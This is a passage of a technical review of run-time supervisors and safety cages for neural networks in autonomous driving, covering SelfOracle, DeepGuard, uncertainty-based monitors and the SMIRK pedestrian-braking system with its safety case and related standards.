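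Guérin and colleagues also found that Outside-the-Box works slightly better when its training excludes images the network misclassifies. Supervisors are usually shown all the network's training images as examples of safe input, although the ResNet-34 in this study misclassified 127 of its 50,000. Without misclassified images, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, a statistically significant gain, with precision still about 68%. A VAE would probably gain less, because a few images barely change what it learns on average, whereas the ranges in Outside-the-Box stretch to include the most extreme example. Excluding these images would also require the network's answers on the training set, which would make an input-only supervisor less independent of the network.

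All six supervisors read hidden values or raw class scores, so the experiment does not compare them with input-only supervisors. But the criterion works for both kinds of supervisor, and Dang and colleagues adopted it for their study of thresholds. However, it counts errors only on collected and labelled images, so a supervisor that catches every error in fog may still miss errors in snow. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend including unfamiliar images in error tests, which they say researchers rarely do.

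For networks that output a number, "correct" needs a looser definition because a predicted steering angle is almost never exactly right. Dario and colleagues, who work on vision-based aircraft landing, describe the scope as the inputs on which a model is acceptably accurate. In a driving simulator, researchers can check whether the car stays on the road instead of choosing a permitted error in degrees.

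### SelfOracle's warnings

The supervisors that detected ambiguity well in the study by Weiss and colleagues rely on softmax outputs, which a steering network doesn't have. Tests with steering networks therefore compare image-only supervisors with other signs of uncertainty, within one network or across several. These tests have an advantage over still images because, in closed-loop simulation, the network's steering determines what the camera shows next, so small errors can add up or correct themselves, as they would on a road.

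Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle, their image-only supervisor, in the Udacity simulator with three steering networks: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. The networks had learned to imitate human driving in sunshine on three tracks, at up to 30 miles per hour. The researchers added darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination, and varied the intensity over a minute. They counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. They tested each network on each track in eight conditions, including the original sunshine, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each.

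SelfOracle's threshold comes from a gamma distribution fitted to the reconstruction errors from ordinary driving. A gamma distribution suits sums of squared pixel errors if the individual errors are roughly normally distributed. For a VAE on the DAVE-2 data, the fitted distribution had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. A developer who accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames would set the threshold at 0.056, and one who accepts 1% would set it at 0.065. While the car drives, SelfOracle compares the average reconstruction error of the last few frames with the threshold.

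The researchers recorded the drives and evaluated the alarms afterwards, in windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if its window ended more than four seconds before a failure, because later alarms would have left too little time to react. The table shows the results for the VAE version across all three networks.

| | Threshold for 5% false alarms | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
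|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 77.0% (405 of 526) | 55.9% (294 of 526) |
| False-alarm rate in sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False-alarm rate in changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Precision in changed conditions | 28.3% | 32.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the results table gives 4.6% at that setting. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a rate of 4.6% means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in good weather, and a rate of 0.2% means about two.

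The precision figures rest on a strict definition of a false alarm. If the car barely stays on the road in heavy rain, the window counts as normal and an alarm in it counts as false. An alarm that comes several seconds too early also counts as false. A developer might want the car to slow down in both cases.

Stocco and colleagues recorded 765 failures, but the table covers only 526. Most of the missing failures were probably left out because they came too soon after another failure to have a full window before them. The results therefore provide little evidence about a car that fails again shortly after a restart.

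The choice of autoencoder made a large difference. A simple one with a single hidden layer predicted 72.4% of failures at the looser threshold, nearly as many as the VAE, while a convolutional one predicted 3.6%. An LSTM, a network that predicts the current frame from earlier ones, had the highest AUPRC (0.329, against 0.320 for the VAE) but predicted only 9.8% of failures. It ranked the windows well, but its fitted threshold was too high, a problem that can't be seen from AUPRC alone because AUPRC measures only ranking.

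The AUPRC barely fell when the warning had to come earlier, even about six seconds before the failure. Stocco and colleagues advise caution about this result because the simulated weather worsened gradually, so signs of trouble appeared long before each crash. A supervisor that only recognises rain can therefore seem to predict a crash six seconds ahead. A sudden hazard, such as an object falling off a lorry, would not give these early signs.

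### DeepGuard's interventions

SelfOracle's alarms did not affect the car, so the experiment cannot show whether a response would have prevented the failures. *DeepGuard* added responses in the same simulator, with the same three network designs. Its supervisor also uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the response becomes stronger as the error grows:

- **From 0.05 to 0.059:** the system waits to see whether the disturbance passes, and issues a lane-departure warning if the error exceeds 0.055.
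- **From 0.059 to 0.069:** the car also slows down.
- **Above 0.069:** the car brakes to a stop and hands control to a human driver.

With a VAE, the supervisor predicted 80% to 93% of failures, depending on the steering network, and the responses prevented 88% to 91% of the predicted failures. Multiplying the two rates for each network suggests that the system prevented 71% to 85% of all failures.

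This is the most direct evidence that an input-only supervisor can make a simulated car safer, but it has two weaknesses. First, once the car brakes, nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have crashed. Counting prevented crashes reliably requires running each drive twice, with and without the supervisor's responses, and the paper describes no such pairs. Second, the developers designed the strongest response around the error level above which most collisions had occurred in their own experiments. Cars on new tracks could crash at lower errors or drive safely at higher ones.

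*DeepGuard* claims a clear improvement over SelfOracle, with 93% of failures predicted instead of 77%. However, the 93% is for the best steering network, while the 77% covers all three. Pooling the published counts for the VAE versions gives 84% for DeepGuard and 77% for SelfOracle, with false-alarm rates of 12.0% and 11.9%. The remaining seven-point gap could reflect differences between the experiments, because the SelfOracle counts are identical to those in the original paper, while the DeepGuard counts come from newly trained networks and new drives.

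The developers also criticise SelfOracle for responding only after a failure. They seem to have misread its evaluation. The researchers excluded the "healing period", the time after a crash, from scoring and counted alarms only if they came before the failure.

False alarms are more harmful when the car acts on them. The VAE version had a false-alarm rate between 10% and 15% in changed conditions. The published counts do not distinguish lane-departure warnings from emergency stops, and the tests did not measure the risk of rear-end collisions from needless stops.

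### Attention maps and disagreeing networks

Neither of these supervisors uses any information from the steering network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with monitors that use such information. Two of the three researchers had helped build SelfOracle.

One of these monitors, ThirdEye, uses attention maps, which explanation methods compute to show which parts of an image matter most to the network's output. It derives an anomaly score from each map, either by averaging the map's pixels or by running an autoencoder on it. The autoencoder version applies SelfOracle's technique to information from inside the network, so unlike SelfOracle, it could flag an ordinary-looking frame if the map highlighted trees instead of the lane. Grewal and colleagues point out that attention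 is only a proxy for uncertainty and that computing the maps takes considerable time.

They tested two more direct estimates, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble, which runs several networks trained from different random starting values. Both use the spread of the steering angles as the anomaly score. Suppose five networks output 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees on one frame, and 2, −3, 6, 0 and 5 degrees on another. The average is 2 degrees on both frames, so the car steers the same way, but the standard deviation is 0.06 degrees on the first and 3.3 on the second.

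The test used DAVE-2 networks and more than 70 existing simulations with over 250 failures. Grewal and colleagues report that the uncertainty methods detected 6% to 15% more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Deep ensembles detected the most, and did so without false alarms. The best configuration reached 94% on the $F_3$ score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P R}{9P + R}$$

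This measure strongly favours recall. A monitor that predicts every failure still scores 91% even if half its alarms are false. The absence of false alarms is therefore more informative to a developer than the 94% score.

The methods differ in how much access they need. Grewal and colleagues added a dropout layer between all the layers of DAVE-2, so the modified network drives the car. An ensemble leaves the original network unchanged but requires training the other members and running all of them in the vehicle. *MarMot* (2023), which its developers also compared with SelfOracle's autoencoders, uses metamorphic relations, which state how an output should respond to a known change in the input. For example, mirroring a road image should reverse the steering angle.

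| Monitor | Needs while driving | Needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | The camera image | The steering network's training images |
| *DeepGuard* | The camera image and control of speed and brakes | Training images and an error level for each response |
| ThirdEye | The network's internals, to compute attention maps | Maps from ordinary driving |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several runs of the network with dropout active | Dropout layers, added if the network has none |
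| Deep ensemble | The outputs of several networks on every frame | The training data and a network design to train |
| *MarMot* | The network's answers to altered images | Rules for how the output should change |

Grewal and colleagues note that researchers often call SelfOracle a black-box method although it needs the training images. Getting those images may be the main obstacle for a carmaker with a sealed steering unit. If the supplier shares them, the carmaker could also train its own ensemble. But the spread of the ensemble's outputs would describe the carmaker's networks, which may give similar outputs on frames where the supplier's network is wrong.

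### Failures on familiar roads

Grewal and colleagues used simulations with two kinds of failure. Some come from weather and darkness that were not in the network's training data. Others come from mutation testing, in which researchers introduce faults into the network to imitate mistakes such as too little training data or badly chosen settings.

This choice affects the ranking. If a faulty network drives on a sunny road, the images are familiar and an image-only supervisor has no basis for rejecting them. The view might become unusual enough to raise the score only when the car drifts towards the edge. Closed-loop driving therefore gives such a supervisor a chance to detect an error through its consequences, which a test on still images does not. It is doubtful that the supervisor can do so more than four seconds before a crash.

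The mix of failures in a test can change which supervisor predicts more of them. Suppose an image-only supervisor predicts 80% of weather failures and 20% of failures from planted faults, while an ensemble predicts 75% of each. If all the failures come from weather, the image-only supervisor predicts more of them than the ensemble. If half come from weather and half from planted faults, it predicts only 50% overall, compared with the ensemble's 75%. SelfOracle's original test counted failures only in unfamiliar conditions and used the sunny drives only to measure false alarms, which favours an image-only supervisor. Including planted faults shifts the advantage towards monitors that use the network, so a developer would need to know how often each kind of failure occurs on the road.

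The simulated weather may also have made the image-only supervisors look better than they are. The Udacity simulator draws rain as 100 to 10,000 particles per second, and an autoencoder may react to the way the particles are drawn. Keser and colleagues' best encoder, for example, did much better on synthetic rain than on real rain. *DeepGuard* defends the simulator by citing a 2020 comparison by Haq and colleagues, in which simulated and real data led to similar predictions. That is some evidence that driving networks behave on simulated images as they do on real ones, but the same may not be true of supervisors.

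All these tests also use networks that turn an image directly into driving commands. Grewal and colleagues leave systems with separate perception and planning for future work. In such a system, a missed car does not always lead to a crash, since radar may detect the car or the network may find it in the next frame. A supervisor could therefore predict quite a different share of failures in these systems.

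### Two supervisors together

Weiss and colleagues conclude that developers will need several diverse supervisors to cover every kind of difficult input, although they tested their 16 supervisors separately. The simplest way to combine two supervisors is to reject a frame if either one does, but this also combines their false alarms. Two supervisors that each reject 5% of ordinary frames would together reject 9.75% if their false alarms were independent, and 10% if they never coincided.

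To keep the total at 5%, the developer would have to limit each supervisor to about 2.5%, and stricter thresholds miss more failures. The share of failures that SelfOracle predicted fell by 21 percentage points when the researchers tightened its threshold from 5% to 1%. The second supervisor must catch enough extra failures to make up for such losses. A VAE and a softmax threshold look like a promising pair for a mix of ambiguous and corrupted images. They would do less well on simple invalid images like the digits in the clothing test, where one performed at chance and the other reached only 0.73.

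A vehicle could also respond differently to each supervisor. Weiss and colleagues describe a medical system that passes unfamiliar scans to a human expert, reports probabilities for ambiguous ones and rejects images that are not scans. In a car, an unfamiliar frame could trigger the safe-track, while if the classification is ambiguous between two kinds of vehicle, the planner could allow for both. The softmax supervisor would then cause fewer unnecessary stops. Stocco and colleagues list hybrid confidence measures and automatic responses as future work. A convincing test would need to run the same drives with each supervisor alone, with both, and with neither.

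## Safety cases, practitioner studies and published vehicle designs

Even when a supervisor performs well in tests, developers still have to decide what the car does after a rejection and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Swedish SMILE projects did both for their emergency-braking system SMIRK and made its code, data and safety case public.

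### What practitioners wanted from a cage

Borg and colleagues discussed deep learning for safety-critical perception in six workshops with industry partners, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. Their running example was a neural network that detects animals in camera images. It can miss an animal, which risks a collision, or report one that isn't there, which risks needless braking. The participants wanted the network to avoid both errors even in dusk, rain or sun glare. They called this robustness, though in discussion they often used the word to mean little more than "something you can trust".

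Training data raised more specific problems. For example, the participants did not know to what extent images from a car could be used to train a network for a truck, whose camera sits higher. They saw a need to measure how well training data match the environment where the vehicle will operate. An input-only supervisor is designed to make a similar measurement for each frame. The participants envisaged a cage of this kind, with the safe-track as its fallback, but the workshops did not test it.

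Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, 20 of them from the automotive industry and 14 from aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found machine-learning features particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. Of the possible remedies, respondents rated simulated test cases highest and probabilistic methods lowest. Probabilistic methods include calculating a network's uncertainty, so they are the closest category to an output-based supervisor. But safety cages were not on the list, so the ratings are not evidence that practitioners preferred to monitor the input. The respondents were also a convenience sample, and none considered themselves experts in machine learning.

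### Two demonstrators on a PC

SMILE II implemented the idea in software. Vinnova's summary describes one demonstrator with cages in Pro-SiVIC and another with a network that drives directly from camera images. Both ran on a PC with an Nvidia graphics processor and would have needed further work to run on automotive hardware, so they do not show that a car's own computer could run a cage fast enough alongside its other tasks.

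According to the same summary, Volvo and others considered the cage a promising approach to an unsolved problem. The project's members wrote the summary, which contains no performance figures, so this is an interested party's opinion.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK, the product of SMILE III, is a driver-assistance system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe its design and tests in unusual detail. SMIRK runs only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. They deliberately chose easy operating conditions: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daytime weather, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

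The hazard analysis of SMIRK found two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian (ghost braking), which can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The pedestrian detector has to prevent missed pedestrians, and the safety cage has to prevent ghost braking.

A braking decision takes five steps:

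1. The radar detects an object, and conventional code calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is below four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, an object detector with about 7.5 million parameters that the team trained to find pedestrians and nothing else.
3. If YOLO reports a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether the input resembles the training data.
4. A rule engine checks the result against common sense, for instance that pedestrians do not fly.
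5. If every check passes, SMIRK brakes with full force.

At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is close to the 80 metres over which most of the performance requirements apply. In simplified form, the decision is

$$\text{brake} = (\text{TTC} < 4\ \text{s}) \wedge D \wedge F \wedge R$$

where TTC is the time to collision, $D$ means that the detector reports a pedestrian, $F$ that the autoencoder finds the input familiar and $R$ that the rules hold. All four conditions must be true, so an extra check can prevent SMIRK from braking but can never make it brake.

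SMIRK's safe response to a rejection is therefore to do nothing and leave the driving to the human. *DeepGuard* does the reverse, slowing or stopping the car when the anomaly score is high. SMIRK's response is defensible only because a driver is in charge. A driverless car with the same logic would keep going towards an object that its radar had detected but its cage had rejected.

### Which pixels the autoencoder receives

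The paper's step-by-step description mentions only that the autoencoder receives "the image", but the paper explains in its lessons learned that the developers first used the whole frame. This showed promise for detecting major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road hardly changed the reconstruction error, because most of the error came from the background.

In an invented example, an object fills 4,000 of the frame's 360,960 pixels, and the autoencoder's mean squared error is 0.05 on the object and 0.002 elsewhere. The error averaged over the whole frame is about 0.0025, barely above the 0.002 of an empty road, even though the error on the object is 25 times the background's.

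The developers then tried three ways of isolating the object that YOLO had found. They cut out a square around the middle of its bounding box, padded the whole box with grey pixels to make a square, and stretched the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian. Stretching worked best, and SMIRK uses it.

The autoencoder's dimensions are consistent with this account. It compresses its input by 96.66%, to 1,024 numbers, so the input must have about 30,700 values, or 10,200 colour pixels. Compressing a full colour frame to 1,024 numbers would reduce it by 99.9%.

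SMIRK's supervisor thus combines the two types. It computes its score from pixels alone, not YOLO's confidence, but YOLO's bounding box, which is a network output, determines which pixels it receives.

The cage's autoencoder checks only the contents of the boxes that YOLO draws. It can therefore reject a traffic cone that YOLO has mistaken for a pedestrian, but if YOLO misses a pedestrian, there is no box, so the autoencoder never runs and the car does not brake.

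Moving the autoencoder from the whole frame to the box also left SMIRK unable to react to unusual surroundings. An autoencoder on the whole frame might flag heavy fog even when YOLO detects nobody, and running one autoencoder on the frame and another on the box could preserve both abilities. Borg and colleagues expect future designs to combine different parts of the image. SMIRK would still need another response to fog, because deciding not to brake does not protect a pedestrian whom YOLO has missed.

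Comparing the radar and camera results might help more with missed pedestrians. The radar has already detected an object on a collision course by the time YOLO runs, so a failure to find a pedestrian there could itself be a warning. SMIRK does not treat it as one because its designers assume that the car has other systems for large animals and general collision avoidance.

The mixed arrangement also loses some of the independence that makes input-only supervision attractive. If developers retrain YOLO and its boxes become slightly wider, the autoencoder receives different crops and may score the same pedestrian differently. The developers would then have to recheck the cage's threshold, as they would for an output-based supervisor.

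### The threshold and its exceptions

The autoencoder rejects a crop when its mean squared error exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues chose this value so that the number of rejected samples roughly equalled the number of outliers in their validation images. Those outliers were cylinders, so the threshold depends on a known kind of outlier. Matching the numbers also does not ensure that the supervisor rejects the right samples. With 100 cylinders in the set, a supervisor that rejects 90 cylinders and 10 pedestrians meets the criterion as well as one that rejects only the 100 cylinders.

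SMIRK's autoencoder does not check objects closer than 10 metres, because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that range. The developers attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. This works only because the operating conditions allow just one object at a time.

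This second rule prevents a single missed rejection from causing ghost braking. Suppose YOLO keeps misclassifying a cone as a pedestrian and the autoencoder rejects the cone in 99% of frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, the autoencoder would have an 18% chance of accepting the cone at least once in 20 frames. Making the rejection last removes that risk after the first correct decision.

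However, if the safety cage wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the rule makes that rejection permanent, and SMIRK will not brake for that person at all. Without the rule, the mistake might delay braking by a tenth of a second, until the next frame.

### Results with and without the cage

The team tested the detector with and without the autoencoder on 208,884 images not used in development. Infotiv, a consulting company that had not worked on the detector, led the tests. The images showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which appeared in the training data.

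| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the cage, the detector produced about twice as many false detections as the requirement allows. The cage brought the rate well below the limit and rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. The remaining false detections were boxes that fitted a real pedestrian badly. Braking would have been right in those cases, so the 0.015% figure overstates the risk of ghost braking in this test.

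The cage also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. It removed more correct detections than false ones because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian. The cage rejected all the misidentified shapes and 1.8% of the correct detections. On a road where harmless objects far outnumber pedestrians, a cage with the same rates could remove more false detections than correct ones.

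All 2,762 wrong rejections occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. The cage rejected 3.8% of the detector's correct detections of him, compared with 0.02% for the woman. In an earlier test, with a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes, it had wrongly rejected only 20 correct detections within 80 metres.

The worker's appearance is the likely explanation, since the training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. In discussing the breakdown, Borg and colleagues concentrate on children, whom the detector often missed beyond 80 metres. The construction worker is the more troubling case for a safety cage, because what the autoencoder correctly registered as unfamiliar was a person standing close enough to be in danger.

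SMIRK makes its first check when the time to collision drops to four seconds. A car approaching a standing pedestrian at less than 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h) would by then be within 50 metres, the range where all the wrong rejections occurred, and a rejection would be final. However, the test images came from a stationary car, so 3.8% of frames does not translate directly into 3.8% of encounters.

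The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The written requirement allows two or more missed detections of a pedestrian in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the paper's results tables apply a limit of 3%. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the cage it meets only the 3% limit. If the 1% limit is the intended one, the cage brings SMIRK within its limit on false detections but pushes it over its limit on repeated misses.

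Whether this is a good trade-off depends on the hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues rate ghost braking much harder for the driver to control than a missed pedestrian, which favours a strict cage. That rating assumes an attentive driver, and a missed pedestrian becomes just as hard to control if the driver is looking at a phone.

### Driving tests and stated limits

The team also ran SMIRK in simulated driving. The main tests covered 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a basic shape, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a fast car and a distant pedestrian, occurred at least once. SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The car had slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second by impact in one of these and had barely slowed in the other.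 SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes, and it also passed versions of all 38 scenarios with small random changes.

These tests show that the complete system works under the chosen conditions, but the paper reports no runs with the cage switched off. The detector alone had ignored most of the shapes in the still images, so it is unclear how many of the 13 shape scenarios would have ended in ghost braking without the autoencoder.

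The pedestrian recognition component took a median of 22.0 milliseconds per frame and at most 51.6, well within the 100 milliseconds available at 10 frames per second. SMIRK is written in Python and runs alongside a simulator, and its developers say that software for a real vehicle would need another language. The question SMILE II left open about automotive hardware is therefore still unanswered.

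Borg and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- **Little variety.** Apart from moving clouds, almost nothing in the simulated scenes changes unless a script adds it. The detector learned to tell pedestrians from basic shapes only after the developers added images of cylinders to its training data.
- **Simple radar.** All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes shared a single spherical one. More realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests.
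- **One simulator.** In earlier work, members of the team found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.
- **Partly hidden pedestrians.** The detector missed 16% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, and the cage raised this to 22%.

Geometric shapes are also an easy test of whether a cage can prevent ghost braking. On a real road, a detector is more likely to misclassify objects that resemble pedestrians, such as a statue or a person on a poster. The autoencoder might not flag an image crop showing a life-size photograph of a person as unfamiliar.

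### The cage in the safety case

Borg and colleagues built the safety case with AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring the safety of machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages, from scoping to deployment, and calls for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence. The argument starts with the claim that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements in the stated operating conditions, and divides this into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

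In the safety argument, the cage is the evidence for the claim that the component rejects input unlike its training data. In the deployment stage, it must also support the claim that the design provides "sufficient monitoring of erroneous inputs and outputs" and an acceptable response to them.

The evidence for the first claim is strong for cubes and pyramids in a simulator. The second claim is broader than what the cage can do, because failing to report a pedestrian is also an erroneous output and the cage does not monitor it. For missed pedestrians, the safety case relies on tests before deployment and the assumption that the driver can brake, with no check at run time. That may be acceptable for driver assistance in ideal conditions, but the argument would not hold for a vehicle without a driver.

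Independent scrutiny of the safety case was limited. Representatives of the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and data specifications, and academic peer reviewers assessed the complete safety case when the team submitted the paper. The industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens the validity of its work. In a commercial project, an assessor would want to know who made each decision and who is accountable for it.

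### What the standards leave open

In the SMILE workshops, participants could not say how ISO 26262 applies to a neural network. They asked whether a network counts as a software unit or a component, and whether they could treat misclassifications like hardware failures, for which the standard sets numerical targets. They also did not know what complete test coverage means for a network, or which measure of accuracy a requirement should use. The choice of measure affects supervisors directly, because limits on AUROC, missed outliers and risk at a fixed coverage could each favour a different supervisor.

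SMILE II concluded that ISO 26262 alone cannot accommodate systems based on machine learning and that SOTIF would be more applicable. Borg, Bui and colleagues, in *Public Report SMILE III*, add that the 2019 edition of SOTIF, a preliminary specification, set out what developers should cover but not how to achieve it in practice. Under such a standard, developers must decide whether a monitor reads the image, the hidden layers or the class probabilities, and justify the choice.

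The SMIRK paper describes the SOTIF process as a loop of risk analysis, testing and redesign. The 10-metre rule shows how this loop can affect a cage's design. The developers found that the autoencoder failed at close range, compared the consequences of four possible cut-off distances, changed the design and recorded the weakness in the erroneous behaviour log that AMLAS requires.

AMLAS comes closer to requiring monitoring, because the deployment argument in SMIRK's safety case covers both erroneous inputs and erroneous outputs. However, AMLAS doesn't specify which signals a monitor should read. A developer with only an input-based supervisor could use that supervisor to support the argument about inputs, but would need other evidence for outputs, such as a comparison with radar.

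The SMIRK paper treats the full SOTIF standard and a specification on AI in road vehicles as work in progress. ISO has since published them as ISO 21448:2022 and ISO/PAS 8800:2024, so the paper's safety case is not evidence that a cage of this design conforms to either.

### From single frames to time series

A successor project, SMILE IV, runs until late 2026 and moves from cars to small autonomous vehicles. Vinnova's *Safety analysis and verification/validation of machine learning based systems* lists transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces as two uses. The project plans to develop anomaly detection for time series and a supervisor architecture to go with it.

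A time series could reveal some faults that a single frame cannot, such as a frozen camera. A supervisor could also use several frames before deciding, as an alternative to SMIRK's permanent rejections, but at 70 km/h and 10 frames per second, each additional frame leaves almost two metres less for braking.
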